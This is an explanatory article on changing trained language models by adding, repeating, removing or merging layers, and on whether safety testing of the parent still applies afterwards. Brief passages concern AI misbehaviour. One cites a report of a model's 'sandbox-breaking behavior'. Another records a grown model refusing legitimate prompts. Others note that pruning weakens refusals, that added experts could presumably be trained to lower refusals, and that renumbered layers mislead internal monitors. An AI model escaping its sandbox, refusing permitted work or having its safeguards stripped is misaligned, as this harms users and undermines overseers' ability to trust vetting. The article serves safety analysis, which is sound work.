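# Altering a trained AI model by adding, removing or merging its parts, and whether it stays vetted

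## What altering a trained model means, and what a vetting covers

Altering a trained model means changing the structure or stored numbers of a finished neural network without training a new one from scratch. Engineers do this to make a model larger, to reduce the computation needed to run it, or to combine the skills of several models in one. The original is called the parent model, and the result is the altered model. Alteration matters for safety because developers test models before releasing them. A model is vetted if somebody has tested or examined its particular set of numbers and judged it acceptable for a stated use. If someone then removes a quarter of the model's layers, nobody has tested the resulting network, even though all its numbers come from the vetted model.

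### Weights, architecture and layers

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable constants, called weights, which are set by training. The architecture is the arrangement and size of the network's parts, such as how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how they connect. In the formula y = ax + b, a and b correspond to the weights, and the form of the expression corresponds to the architecture. Adding a term cx² changes the architecture, but as long as c is zero, the formula still gives the same y for every x. Some methods of enlarging networks use this trick.

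Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out layer number $l$ in four steps:

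$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \text{FeedForward}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector that enters the layer, and Norm rescales it to a standard size. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The plus signs represent the residual connection, in which each part adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to a communication channel that every layer takes its input from and adds its result to.

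In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward parts side by side, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. Mistral AI's Mixtral has eight experts and uses two per token, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026). The other six aren't used for that token but still take up memory, so experts are an obvious part to remove.

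Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. It learns to behave as an assistant and to refuse harmful requests mostly during fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on chosen examples. Distillation trains a model to imitate the outputs of another model, the teacher. All of these adjust the same weights. Refusals do not usually depend on a separate set of weights that an engineer could leave alone while removing others.

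### Why a network survives losing a layer

Treat a whole layer as one function $f_l$. The residual connection then reads

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l),$$

and following it from bottom to top gives the final state as a sum, the embedded input plus one contribution from each layer:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(x_l).$$

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that each layer adds its output to its input to work out when a layer can be removed. If layer $l$ is deleted, the next layer receives $x_l$ instead of $x_l + f_l(x_l)$. If $f_l(x_l)$ is a twentieth as long as $x_l$, the next layer's input is off by about five per cent. This error affects every later layer, so deleting an early layer should do more harm than deleting a late one. Several consecutive layers are a good candidate for deletion if the state entering the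 first is close to the state leaving the last.

Deleting a layer does much more damage in a network without residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The next layer was trained only on the deleted layer's outputs, and it now receives the outputs of the layer before that, which may look nothing like them. Veit and colleagues (2016) tested deletion in image networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Deleting a layer broke a conventional 15-layer network but mostly did not break a residual one.

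The same arithmetic covers copying. Running a layer twice gives

$$x + f(x) + f(x + f(x)).$$

If $f(x)$ is small, the second pass starts from nearly the same input as the first, so the layer adds roughly the same contribution twice. Normalization also helps, because even if the residual stream has grown in magnitude, it is rescaled to its usual size before entering the next part.

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's layers to a line of painters who pass a canvas along, each adding a few strokes or handing it on untouched. If one painter is sent home, or two neighbours swap places, the line still produces a painting. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found that small language models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy when a layer was deleted or two neighbouring layers were swapped.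 Removing the first layer, however, wrecks the model, as Belrose and colleagues (2023) had also found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

Layers are still not interchangeable. When Sun and colleagues replaced a run of middle layers with copies of the centre one, performance fell quickly towards random guessing, the worst result of any rearrangement they tried. Running the same layers repeatedly can also reduce performance. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran stretches of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model three times over. Every choice of stretch lowered accuracy on a pronoun-resolution test, sometimes to near chance. They attribute this to the repeated layers receiving inputs with different statistics from those in training. Averaging each repeated state with the earlier ones removed the damage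 and gave small gains, mostly within the margin of error.

Measurements show that the stream looks much the same from one layer to the next, but this doesn't mean that most layers do very little. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) uses a measure of depth that equals the number of layers $L$ if the successive states are unrelated, and 1 if they are all alike. If every layer adds something of equal size and completely unrelated to what the others add, the measure is still only $2L/(L+1)$, which is 1.94 for 32 layers and can never reach 2. This happens because the stream is a running total, so it resembles its recent states whatever the layers are doing. To learn what a layer contributes, one has to remove it and see what changes. Csordás and colleagues did this with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They found that layers in the second half add much less relative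 to the stream and that later layers hardly depend on them, but that these second-half layers matter as much as earlier ones for the token the model is currently predicting.

### Adding, repeating, removing, merging

The alterations differ in what they touch.

| Alteration | Architecture | Weights | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding parts | Larger | Parent's kept, new ones added | Not needed to run the model, but needed for any gain |
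| Repeating layers | Deeper | Parent's values, some of them used more than once | Optional, usual |
| Removing parts | Smaller | A subset of the parent's | Optional, usual |
| Merging | Unchanged | Potentially all different | None |

Adding parts can make a network wider, with bigger matrices inside each layer, or deeper, with more layers. In function-preserving growth, the engineer chooses the new weights so that the enlarged model at first computes exactly what the parent did. Residual connections make this easy because they add a layer's output to its input x, so a new layer that outputs zero leaves x unchanged, like the cx² term with c set to zero. The new layer is useless until training changes its weights, so this kind of growth nearly always comes with more training.

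Repeating layers is cruder. *LESA* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two patterns. In a network with layers 1 2 3 4, interpolation puts each copy next to its original (1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4), while stacking copies a whole run (1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4). Further pretraining usually follows, and the combination is called depth up-scaling. Repetition is a slightly odd case for vetting because, before any further pretraining, every weight value in the altered model also occurs in the parent, yet the two models compute different functions.

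Structured pruning removes whole parts of a model, such as layers, neurons, attention heads or experts. To choose which layers to cut, Gromov and colleagues pass sample text through the model, measure the angle between the state entering a block of consecutive layers and the state leaving it, and remove the block with the smallest angle. The remaining parts keep their old weights unless the engineer adds a short round of training, called healing, to repair the join. The healing data can be ordinary text or, with distillation, the original model's outputs.

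Merging combines two or more models of the same architecture weight by weight, in the simplest case by averaging. It needs no training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. Averaging generally doesn't work for unrelated networks. Song and Zheng explain that reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of n units has n! such orderings, and two networks trained separately will have unrelated ones, so averaging them mixes units that have nothing to do with each other. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model keep its ordering and stay close to its weights, so merging is mostly done among such models.

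### What a vetting consists of

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows what a thorough vetting looks like. Much of the document, which is more than 200 pages long, covers benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) in areas such as programming, mathematics and biology.

Red-teaming is less orderly. People or programs try to make the model do what it should not. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get working software exploits out of Fable 5.1, and did not obtain one from that model alone. Fable 5.1 runs behind classifiers, separate programs that block risky requests, so this result does not apply to a copy of the weights running without them.

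Refusal tests come in pairs because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts alone. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Anthropic measured how often the model avoided helping with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless requests that sounded sensitive. With no system prompt (the standing instructions a product places before the user's text), the rates were 94.67 per cent and 0 per cent. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat site, the same weights produced rates of 99.53 per cent and 0.34 per cent. A refusal rate therefore applies to a set of weights in a particular set-up, and is incomplete if quoted without it.

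A vetting can also include white-box analyses, in which researchers examine the intermediate numbers a network computes on its way to an answer, for example to look for signs of concealment. For small networks, such as simple controllers, a program called a verifier can sometimes prove that the output stays within limits for every input in a given range. This is much stronger evidence than benchmarks and red-teaming provide, because they only sample the inputs. Such proofs are far out of reach for large language models.

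All this evidence is about one particular set of weights. Anthropic states that, unless it specifies otherwise, its results come from the final snapshot, the copy of the weights saved at the end of training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations at each stage of development, with a safety review before a model may enter the next. The tested model sometimes differs from the released one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that outside bodies, including the evaluator METR, tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR had an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model that went on sale. Someone had to judge that the findings still applied to the released model,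 even though no one had altered it by adding, removing or merging parts.

### Three arguments for carrying the evidence over

The safe course would be to vet every altered model from scratch. But a vetting takes teams of people weeks, while anyone with the files can merge two models in an afternoon. People are therefore tempted to reuse the parent model's results, and three arguments could justify doing so.

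One is that the two models compute the same function. If they give the same output for every input, no behavioural test can distinguish them, and every score, refusal rate and red-team result holds for both. Anthropic used this argument when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: it assessed the alignment of Mythos 5 and expected a similar level in Fable 5, because the underlying model is the same. The weights were identical in that case, but the argument also works for different weights, as with reordered units or an added layer that outputs zero. It is the strongest of the three, though a white-box finding about a neuron in layer 20 still needs relabelling if that layer is now layer 25. Developers also enlarge a model in order to change its function through further training, and the guarantee ends at the first training step that does so.

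Even if the functions differ, someone may be able to prove that the difference is small. Suppose a controller's output must stay at or below 10, and a verifier has shown that the parent network's output never exceeds 8. If the altered network's output is provably within 1 of the parent's, it never exceeds 9, which is within the limit, and nobody needs to redo the original proof.

The same reasoning is valid for language models but nearly useless, because small differences add up over many tokens. If the alteration changes the probability of any set of possible next tokens by at most 0.001, whatever the preceding text, the differences can still add up to 0.3 over a 300-token answer. When the parent model refuses 95 per cent of harmful prompts, the altered model is then guaranteed only to refuse at least 65 per cent. Even 0.001 is an optimistic assumption, since the limit has to hold for every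 possible text, not just those that were tested.

Merging has a bound of its own, which Song and Zheng give for the average of two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\mathcal{L}\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} + \frac{\beta}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the model's average prediction error, and β limits how sharply the loss can curve. The bound explains why closely related models merge well, because its last term shrinks with the square of the distance between them. It is of little use for vetting, because the average loss over ordinary text can stay almost the same while the model's answers to a few dangerous prompts change completely.

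The remaining argument is from experience: other people have altered models in this way and the results behaved like the originals, so this one probably will too. Most reuse of evidence has to rest on something like this, and it is only as good as the range of behaviors people measured. In experiments by Gromov and colleagues, question answering survived deep cuts that damaged mathematical reasoning, so a steady score on one test is poor evidence about another. It is even poorer evidence about refusals, which *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found to weaken when engineers prune weights or store them at lower precision.

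*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) makes a bolder version of this claim about merging a fine-tuned model back towards its base, the pretrained model it came from. It argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base alone. In its tests on two model families, scores on a toxicity test fell as the base's share grew and levelled off around the base's own score, while hazardous knowledge barely changed. These results give the claim some support, but "inherently" is too strong, because averaging weights does not average behaviour, and two tests cannot show that it does. The larger problem is that the claim only compares the merge with the base, which has not had the fine-tuning that teaches refusals. A merge could therefore be as safe as the base and still have lost most of the behaviour that the fine-tuned model was vetted for.

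## Net2Net and LLaMA Pro: adding parts that at first change nothing

The claim that an altered model computes the same function as its parent has its clearest support in a method that Google researchers devised to save training time. In 2015 a large image network could take weeks to train, and engineers who wanted a slightly bigger one usually started again from random weights. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, showed how to start the bigger network from what the smaller one had already learned. If the parent computes $f(x;\theta)$, the engineer picks weights $\theta'$ for the enlarged network $g$ so that

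$$f(x;\theta) = g(x;\theta') \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

and training continues from there.

### Making a layer wider

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. To widen a layer, Net2Net copies a neuron along with its incoming weights. The copy receives the same inputs, so its output always equals the original's. The next layer would then count that output twice, so Net2Net divides each outgoing weight by the number of copies, including the original.

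Suppose a neuron outputs 3 and its outgoing weight is 4. It contributes 3 × 4 = 12 to the next layer. After copying, there are two neurons that output 3, each with an outgoing weight of 2, and together they contribute 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 12. If another input makes the neuron output 5, both networks get 20. In general, if neuron $j$ of the wider layer is a copy of the parent's neuron $g(j)$, and $c_j$ neurons in the wider layer share that original, the new weights $U$ follow from the old weights $W$:

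$$U^{\text{in}}_{k,j} = W^{\text{in}}_{k,g(j)}, \qquad U^{\text{out}}_{j,h} = \frac{1}{c_j}\, W^{\text{out}}_{g(j),h}$$

Identical copies of a neuron receive identical corrections during training, so they stay identical and the extra neuron adds nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copies, unless the training procedure already has enough randomness to separate them. With the noise, the enlarged network only approximately matches the parent, even before training resumes.

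Net2Net tested the method on Inception, an image classifier. The researchers trained a narrow version with about 30 per cent of the usual weights in most layers, widened it to the standard size and trained it further. The widened network reached the same accuracy as a standard network trained from scratch, but sooner.

### Making a network deeper

To deepen a network, Net2Net inserts a layer whose matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. This works only if applying the layer's nonlinear function twice gives the same result as applying it once, which is true of replacing negative numbers with zero but not of the older S-shaped functions.

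In a transformer, the engineer can rely on the residual connections instead. A block's attention and feed-forward parts each end in a matrix called the output projection. If both projections are zero, the block returns x + 0 = x, whatever its other weights are. Engineers usually copy those other weights from a neighbouring block, though *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2025) averages the weights of two neighbours after matching up their neurons.

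The position of the zeros affects whether the new block can learn. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) analyzes an earlier proposal to put them in the normalization step at the start of each part. The block then also returns x, but in the Llama architecture the gradient for the feed-forward part's normalization weights is zero too, so those weights never change. If the zeros are in the output projections instead, those projections change at the first training step, and the rest of the block can learn after that. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) uses the same method to add blocks and attention heads to a vision model.

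### What a vetting keeps at the moment of growth

If an enlarged model computes exactly the same function as its parent, the parent's behavioural results and any proofs about its outputs still hold until training resumes, except for the effects of rounding. Adding zero introduces no rounding error, but a widened layer sums more terms, perhaps in a different order, so the last digits can differ. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and so the rest of the answer. Running the parent on different hardware can have the same effect, so rounding is hardly a reason to repeat the vetting.

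Findings about the model's insides are more fragile, and some become false immediately. Suppose a researcher found that deleting the neuron in the example removes a contribution of 12. The widened network gives the same output as the original on every input, but deleting the neuron now removes only 6, because its copy still supplies the other 6.

Renumbering the layers can also cause a program that monitors the model's internal states to read the wrong layer. LLaMA Pro's recipe inserts a new block after every fourth block, so position 20 now holds a new block. A program that still reads the state there will get what used to come out of block 16 instead of block 20. Updating the program's layer numbers fixes this as long as the new blocks do nothing.

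Equal outputs also don't show how a model will respond to further training. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) added neurons to a small picture-drawing network from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The widened network drew nearly the same picture as before, but it forgot more of it than the original did when trained on variations. Anyone who vets a model with public weights will want to know how easily fine-tuning removes its refusals, and a result for the original does not carry over to a grown copy, even if the two give identical answers before fine-tuning.

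### LLaMA Pro

LLaMA Pro applied this kind of growth to a language model in January 2024. It started from LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters and 32 blocks. The developers divided the blocks into eight groups of four, copied the top block of each group, set the copy's output projections to zero and placed the copy on top of the group. The resulting model had 40 blocks and 8.3 billion parameters. They then froze the old blocks, so that training could not change them, and trained only the eight new ones on about 80 billion tokens of Python code and mathematics. Training took about a week on 16 GPUs.

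CodeLLaMA-7B is a useful comparison, because Meta made it from the same parent by training all the weights on 500 billion tokens.

| Test (score in per cent) | LLaMA2-7B (parent) | LLaMA Pro | CodeLLaMA-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.9 | 47.9 | 31.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.6 | 77.9 | 60.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 13.1 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
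| MBPP (Python) | 20.1 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

The scores are very low by current standards, but LLaMA Pro clearly gained most of the programming skill and lost almost none of the general skill, while CodeLLaMA lost a lot of general skill.

The developers also had LLaMA Pro answer general questions and checked, at each token, what the parent would have put next after the same text. In 92.6 per cent of positions, the parent ranked the same token first. That is close agreement for a skills test, but at that rate a 300-token answer contains about 22 tokens that the parent would not have ranked first.

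None of this shows how adding blocks affects refusals. LLaMA2-7B is a pretrained model without the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse, so it had little refusal behavior to lose. The assistant version, LLaMA Pro - Instruct, came from a later round of fine-tuning that changed all 40 blocks, including the old ones. *LLaMA Pro* does not test either model for refusals or harmful answers.

### Stacking, and copying one part into several experts

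Other ways of growing a model do not keep its outputs exactly the same. In stacking, the copied layers keep their working output projections, so the model's function changes immediately and further training has to repair it, as with SOLAR 10.7B. Developers accept this because starting a large model this way takes little compute. Cao and colleagues report that *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) found growing in depth trained more efficiently than growing in width.

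Stacking seems to suit young models better than finished ones. In a well-trained network, the typical size of the weights rises slowly from layer to layer. Stacking breaks this pattern because it puts a copy of an early layer directly after a late one. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, got better results from well-trained models by placing each copied layer next to its original. They grew a mixture-of-experts model from 17 to 35 billion parameters by doubling its layers, then to 70 billion by doubling its experts, with over a trillion tokens of training in all. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. After that much training, the vetting of the 17-billion-parameter model is evidence about that earlier model, not the enlarged one.

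Engineers can also convert an ordinary, "dense" model into a mixture-of-experts model, which is called upcycling. In the basic version, every expert starts as a copy of the dense model's feed-forward part, and *Router Upcycling* (2025) and similar work add a new router to choose among them. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) points out that the router's choices make no difference at first. If two chosen experts both output 12 and the router weights them 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 12 = 12, as it would be with any other weights that add up to one.

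Finer divisions need more care. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes cutting the feed-forward part into two halves and copying each half. The output then matches the dense model's only if the router always picks one copy of each half. The engineers arrange this by giving both sets of copies the same router weights, though training can later undo this. Many upcycling recipes don't try to match the dense model's output. Wang and colleagues note that these recipes add noise of 50 per cent or more so that the experts will diverge.

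### Whether freezing the old weights protects old behaviour

*LLaMA Pro* credits its frozen blocks with preserving the old skills. But freezing a block fixes only its output for a given input, and a new block below it can change that input. For example, a frozen layer that doubles its input turns 3 into 6. If a new block below it has learned to add 1, the frozen layer receives 4 and outputs 8, even though none of the old weights have changed.

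LLaMA Pro reports this problem in its own experiments with training on legal text. With eight new blocks spread through the model, it averaged 56.7 per cent on five general tests. With all eight at the bottom, it averaged 29.4 per cent, and its MMLU score fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The spread-out version also scored lower on MMLU than the parent model, 41.7 per cent against 46.9, and only slightly higher than the 41.1 per cent from ordinary fine-tuning of every weight.

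In *SCALE*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They taught a small model facts about invented people, added four zero-output blocks to its original twelve, and trained the new blocks on questions about other people. Accuracy on questions about the original people fell to about 15 per cent within 200 steps, as fast as with full fine-tuning. The model had only 160 million parameters, and the growth methods used a learning rate ten times that of the original experiment, so this is close to a worst case. Forgetting was milder in a more ordinary test, where they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Korean web text.

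| Method | English average | MMLU | Korean average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent (Llama 3.2 1B) | 47.1 | 36.8 | 51.2 |
| All weights trained | 42.8 | 26.0 | 57.2 |
| New blocks only, as in LLaMA Pro | 44.6 | 34.4 | 55.8 |
| SCALE-Preserve | 46.1 | 33.8 | 53.1 |
| SCALE-Route | 46.5 | 36.3 | 55.5 |

Freezing cut the English loss by about two fifths here, which is worth having but isn't preservation.

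The SCALE methods widen the network and come with a theorem. Each layer's state $X$ gains an extra part $E$, and each weight matrix $W$ gains three companions, $A$, $B$ and $C$. Multiplying then gives

$$\text{old part} = WX + AE, \qquad \text{new part} = BX + CE.$$

If $A$ is zero and stays frozen, the old part is always $WX$, so nothing from the new part can reach it in any layer, however long training continues. Lee and colleagues prove this for a simplified network without attention, and in the real model the old part of the state also did not change.

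The theorem protects only an intermediate quantity. The final prediction adds scores computed from the new part to those computed from the old, so the vetted model's answers can still change. SCALE-Preserve, which follows the theorem's conditions in every layer, lost three points on MMLU, while SCALE-Route, which relaxes them in the upper layers, lost less than half a point.

The best retention result comes from *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues, 2026), which doubled the feed-forward parts of Gemma 3 1B by the Net2Net rule and trained only the copies. Because the originals stay frozen, the copies diverge from them during training without added noise, so the growth step can leave the model's outputs exactly unchanged. The enlarged model matched full fine-tuning on new tasks such as translation, while its score on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, barely changed. Full fine-tuning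 on translation reduced that score almost to zero. Since guessing between WinoGrande's two options would score about 50%, a score near zero probably means the model had stopped answering in the expected form.

However, WinoGrande was the only measure of old skills, and a second experiment contradicts the optimistic reading of LLaMA Pro. When Adila and colleagues added zero-initialized layers instead and again froze the old weights, the old skill declined sharply, and each added layer made the decline worse. They trained on single narrow tasks at five times LLaMA Pro's learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. Retention evidently depends on the data, the learning rate and where the new parts go, none of which is covered by the proof that the expanded model initially matches the original. *ADEPT* (2025) tries to limit the harm by measuring which layers matter least to general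 skills and copying only those.

A modified model can be guaranteed to keep its parent's behaviour on ordinary inputs if those inputs never reach the new weights. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) added a token that stood for multiplication and trained only that token's vector. Accuracy on addition stayed at 100 per cent, whereas it fell to zero with full fine-tuning. A prompt without the new token goes through the same computation as in the parent, so the parent's results still apply to it, provided the model doesn't produce the token itself.

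Freezing the original blocks also makes growth reversible. Deleting LLaMA Pro's eight new blocks restores LLaMA2-7B exactly, so the evidence gathered about that model applies again. After full fine-tuning, recovering the original model requires a saved copy.

### Findings tied to particular layers

Once the new parts are active, relabelling layers is no longer enough to keep white-box findings valid. Adila and colleagues listed the ten attention heads (the parallel units of an attention part) that mattered most for a task, before and after training. Only five of the ten stayed on the list, although no attention weight had changed. Some of that change may be measurement noise. The heads' combined output changed less, and its similarity to the parent's was 0.95 for one task and 0.76 for another.

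Growing a model can also change which layers contribute to its answers. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that gained copied middle layers during pretraining, which made training 29 per cent faster. On a reasoning task, a conventionally trained model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. A finding that the last few layers hardly matter in the conventional model would therefore not apply to the grown ones.

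This is a practical concern for refusals. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved weights between base models and their safety-trained versions, and traced refusal mainly to feed-forward parts and to blocks in the middle of the network, both of which growth methods commonly copy or widen. Even without growth, *SafeEvo* (2026) found that the set of components behind refusals in Llama 3 8B drifted during safety training. After several steps, its similarity to the original set was about 0.60. A record of which components produce refusals therefore becomes outdated with any training, and adding layers creates more ways for that to happen.

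### Refusals in grown models

The main safety measurements on grown models come from *UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a project that grew models to make them safer. The researchers looked for the layers whose internal states best separate harmful from harmless prompts. In those layers, they copied the feed-forward part into several "safety experts" and kept the original, frozen, as a general expert. They trained the safety experts on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, then trained the router to send harmful prompts to the safety experts and harmless ones to the original.

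GPT-4o scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and any answer below 5 counted as safe, which is a lenient standard. Safety scores rose for all six models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of safe answers rose from 80.8 to 92.6 per cent, and general skills barely changed. But five of the six models did worse on XSTest, which uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 96.4 to 82.0 because the expanded model refused many more legitimate questions than the original.

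Both numbers changed while the original feed-forward parts stayed frozen. The method also lets users adjust the balance between the experts after training, so a refusal rate measured on the grown model applies only to the balance used in that test. If added experts can raise the share of safe answers without changing the original weights, someone could presumably train them to lower it.

More often, an engineer adds parts to a safety-trained model for an unrelated purpose, such as programming or a new language, without intending to change what it refuses. Nobody appears to have published refusal rates from before and after such additions.

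## SOLAR 10.7B and RYS-XLarge: making a model deeper by repeating its layers

Copied layers that keep their working weights change a model's answers immediately, unlike the new blocks in LLaMA Pro. Companies usually repair the damage by training the enlarged model on billions of tokens, which ideally makes it better than its parent. But hobbyists have found that some models improve slightly when a few of their middle layers run twice, with no further training. The parent's vetting may not cover even these models.

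### From 32 layers to 48

The South Korean company Upstage released SOLAR 10.7B in December 2023. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, named their method depth up-scaling. They started from Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, and made a second copy of it. They removed the last $m$ layers of the original and the first $m$ layers of the copy, then put the copy on top. If the parent has $n$ layers, each piece keeps $n-m$ of them, so the number of layers in the new model is

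$$s = 2(n-m).$$

Upstage chose $s = 48$ because it wanted a model of between 7 and 13 billion parameters that suited its hardware. With $n = 32$, this requires $m = 32 - 48/2 = 8$. The original contributes layers 1 to 24 and the copy contributes layers 9 to 32, so the text passes through them in this order:

$$1, 2, \dots, 24,\ 9, 10, \dots, 32$$

Layers 9 to 24 run twice, while the first eight and the last eight run once.

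Stacking two whole copies would be simpler, but layer 1 would then follow layer 32. Layer 1 learned to process word vectors that no other layer had touched, and it would instead receive output that is ready to become a prediction. Kim and colleagues describe this mismatch with "layer distance", which is how far apart two connected layers were in the parent. The distance is 1 throughout the parent and 31 at the seam of a full stack. SOLAR connects layer 24 to layer 9, a distance of 15. If $m$ layers are removed from each copy of an $n$-layer parent, the distance at the seam is $(n-m)-(m+1) = n-2m-1$, so removing more layers reduces the distance but leaves a smaller model. With $m = 12$, the distance would be 7, but the model would have 40 layers.

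Even with a distance of 15, the model starts out worse than Mistral 7B. Layer 9 was trained on the output of layer 8, but at the seam it receives the output of layer 24, so it and the layers above it get unfamiliar input. Upstage therefore continued the pretraining with every weight free to change, so that the layers on either side of the seam could adapt to each other. Kim and colleagues report that performance recovered quickly. This training also lets the two copies of a layer diverge and take on different functions.

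| Test (score in per cent) | Mistral 7B (parent) | SOLAR 10.7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC (school science) | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 64.2 | 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 78.4 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Average | 61.0 | 66.0 |

Every score rose, though mathematics accounts for more than half of the total gain. The table can't show how much of the gain came from the extra layers, because SOLAR also had more training than its parent. Cao and colleagues tested this separately on Llama 3.1 8B by giving the unexpanded parent and several enlarged versions the same 1.5 billion tokens of further training. The SOLAR-style model averaged 64.2 per cent and the unexpanded parent 66.3, so the extra layers had made the model worse. But 1.5 billion tokens is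 very little pretraining, so the result shows that a SOLAR-style model needs a lot of training before it is worth having, not that the method fails.

### Choosing and building better layers

Later methods are designed to start from a model that needs less repair. LESA, a 2025 method from Yang and colleagues, uses a small neural network to predict what a layer between two existing ones would look like, instead of copying layers.

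To do this, they take one kind of weight matrix, such as the one that produces attention queries, and place the matrices from all $L$ layers side by side. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then rewrites them as

$$[W_1, \dots, W_L] = U\Sigma\,[V_1, \dots, V_L], \qquad W_i = U\Sigma V_i.$$

All the layers share the building blocks $U\Sigma$, and $V_i$ records how layer $i$ combines them. The small network learns to predict $V_i$ from $V_{i-1}$ and $V_{i+1}$. A 32-layer model provides 30 training examples, and training takes less than five minutes. Given two neighbouring layers, the network produces a $V$ for a new layer between them. In early attempts the predictions shrank almost to zero, so Yang and colleagues added a penalty for predicting the wrong overall size.

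They inserted 16 predicted layers into the upper half of Llama 3 8B and trained only those layers, on recent Wikipedia text. The model averaged 64.3 per cent across a range of language tests, against 62.7 for one built with LLaMA Pro's method and 47.9 for one built with SOLAR's. However, LESA needs enough layers to learn from. When Cao and colleagues used it to enlarge the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, the new model's perplexity (roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step) was 871 before further training. After training, models of that size scored about 12 to 14.

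Cao and colleagues' own method, optimal-transport up-scaling, averages two neighbouring layers, which fails if their neurons come in different orders. Suppose one layer has two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next has the same two the other way round. Averaging by position gives (0.5, 0.5) twice, and both original neurons are lost. The method therefore matches neurons before averaging. The cost $C_{kj}$ of matching neuron $k$ in one layer with neuron $j$ in the next is the distance between their weights, and an algorithm looks for the matching $T$ that minimizes

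$$\sum_{k,j} T_{kj}\,C_{kj}.$$

In the example, it pairs each neuron with its twin, and averaging preserves both. The engineers then set the new layer's output projections to zero, as in LLaMA Pro.

| Method (Llama 3.1 8B, same training text) | Weights trained | Average score | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No expansion | All | 66.3 | not given |
| SOLAR | All | 64.2 | 22 h 54 min |
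| LLaMA Pro | New layers only | 68.5 | 14 h 59 min |
| LESA | New layers only | 68.8 | 12 h 54 min |
| Optimal transport | New layers only | 68.8 | 12 h 52 min |

Matching neurons seems to contribute very little. When Cao and colleagues copied a layer and set its output projections to zero without matching, the average score was 68.82, compared with 68.84 with matching. Even random weights with zeroed outputs reached 68.43. Much of the newer methods' advantage probably comes from freezing the old layers, because the two lowest scores in the table belong to the models in which training changed every weight.

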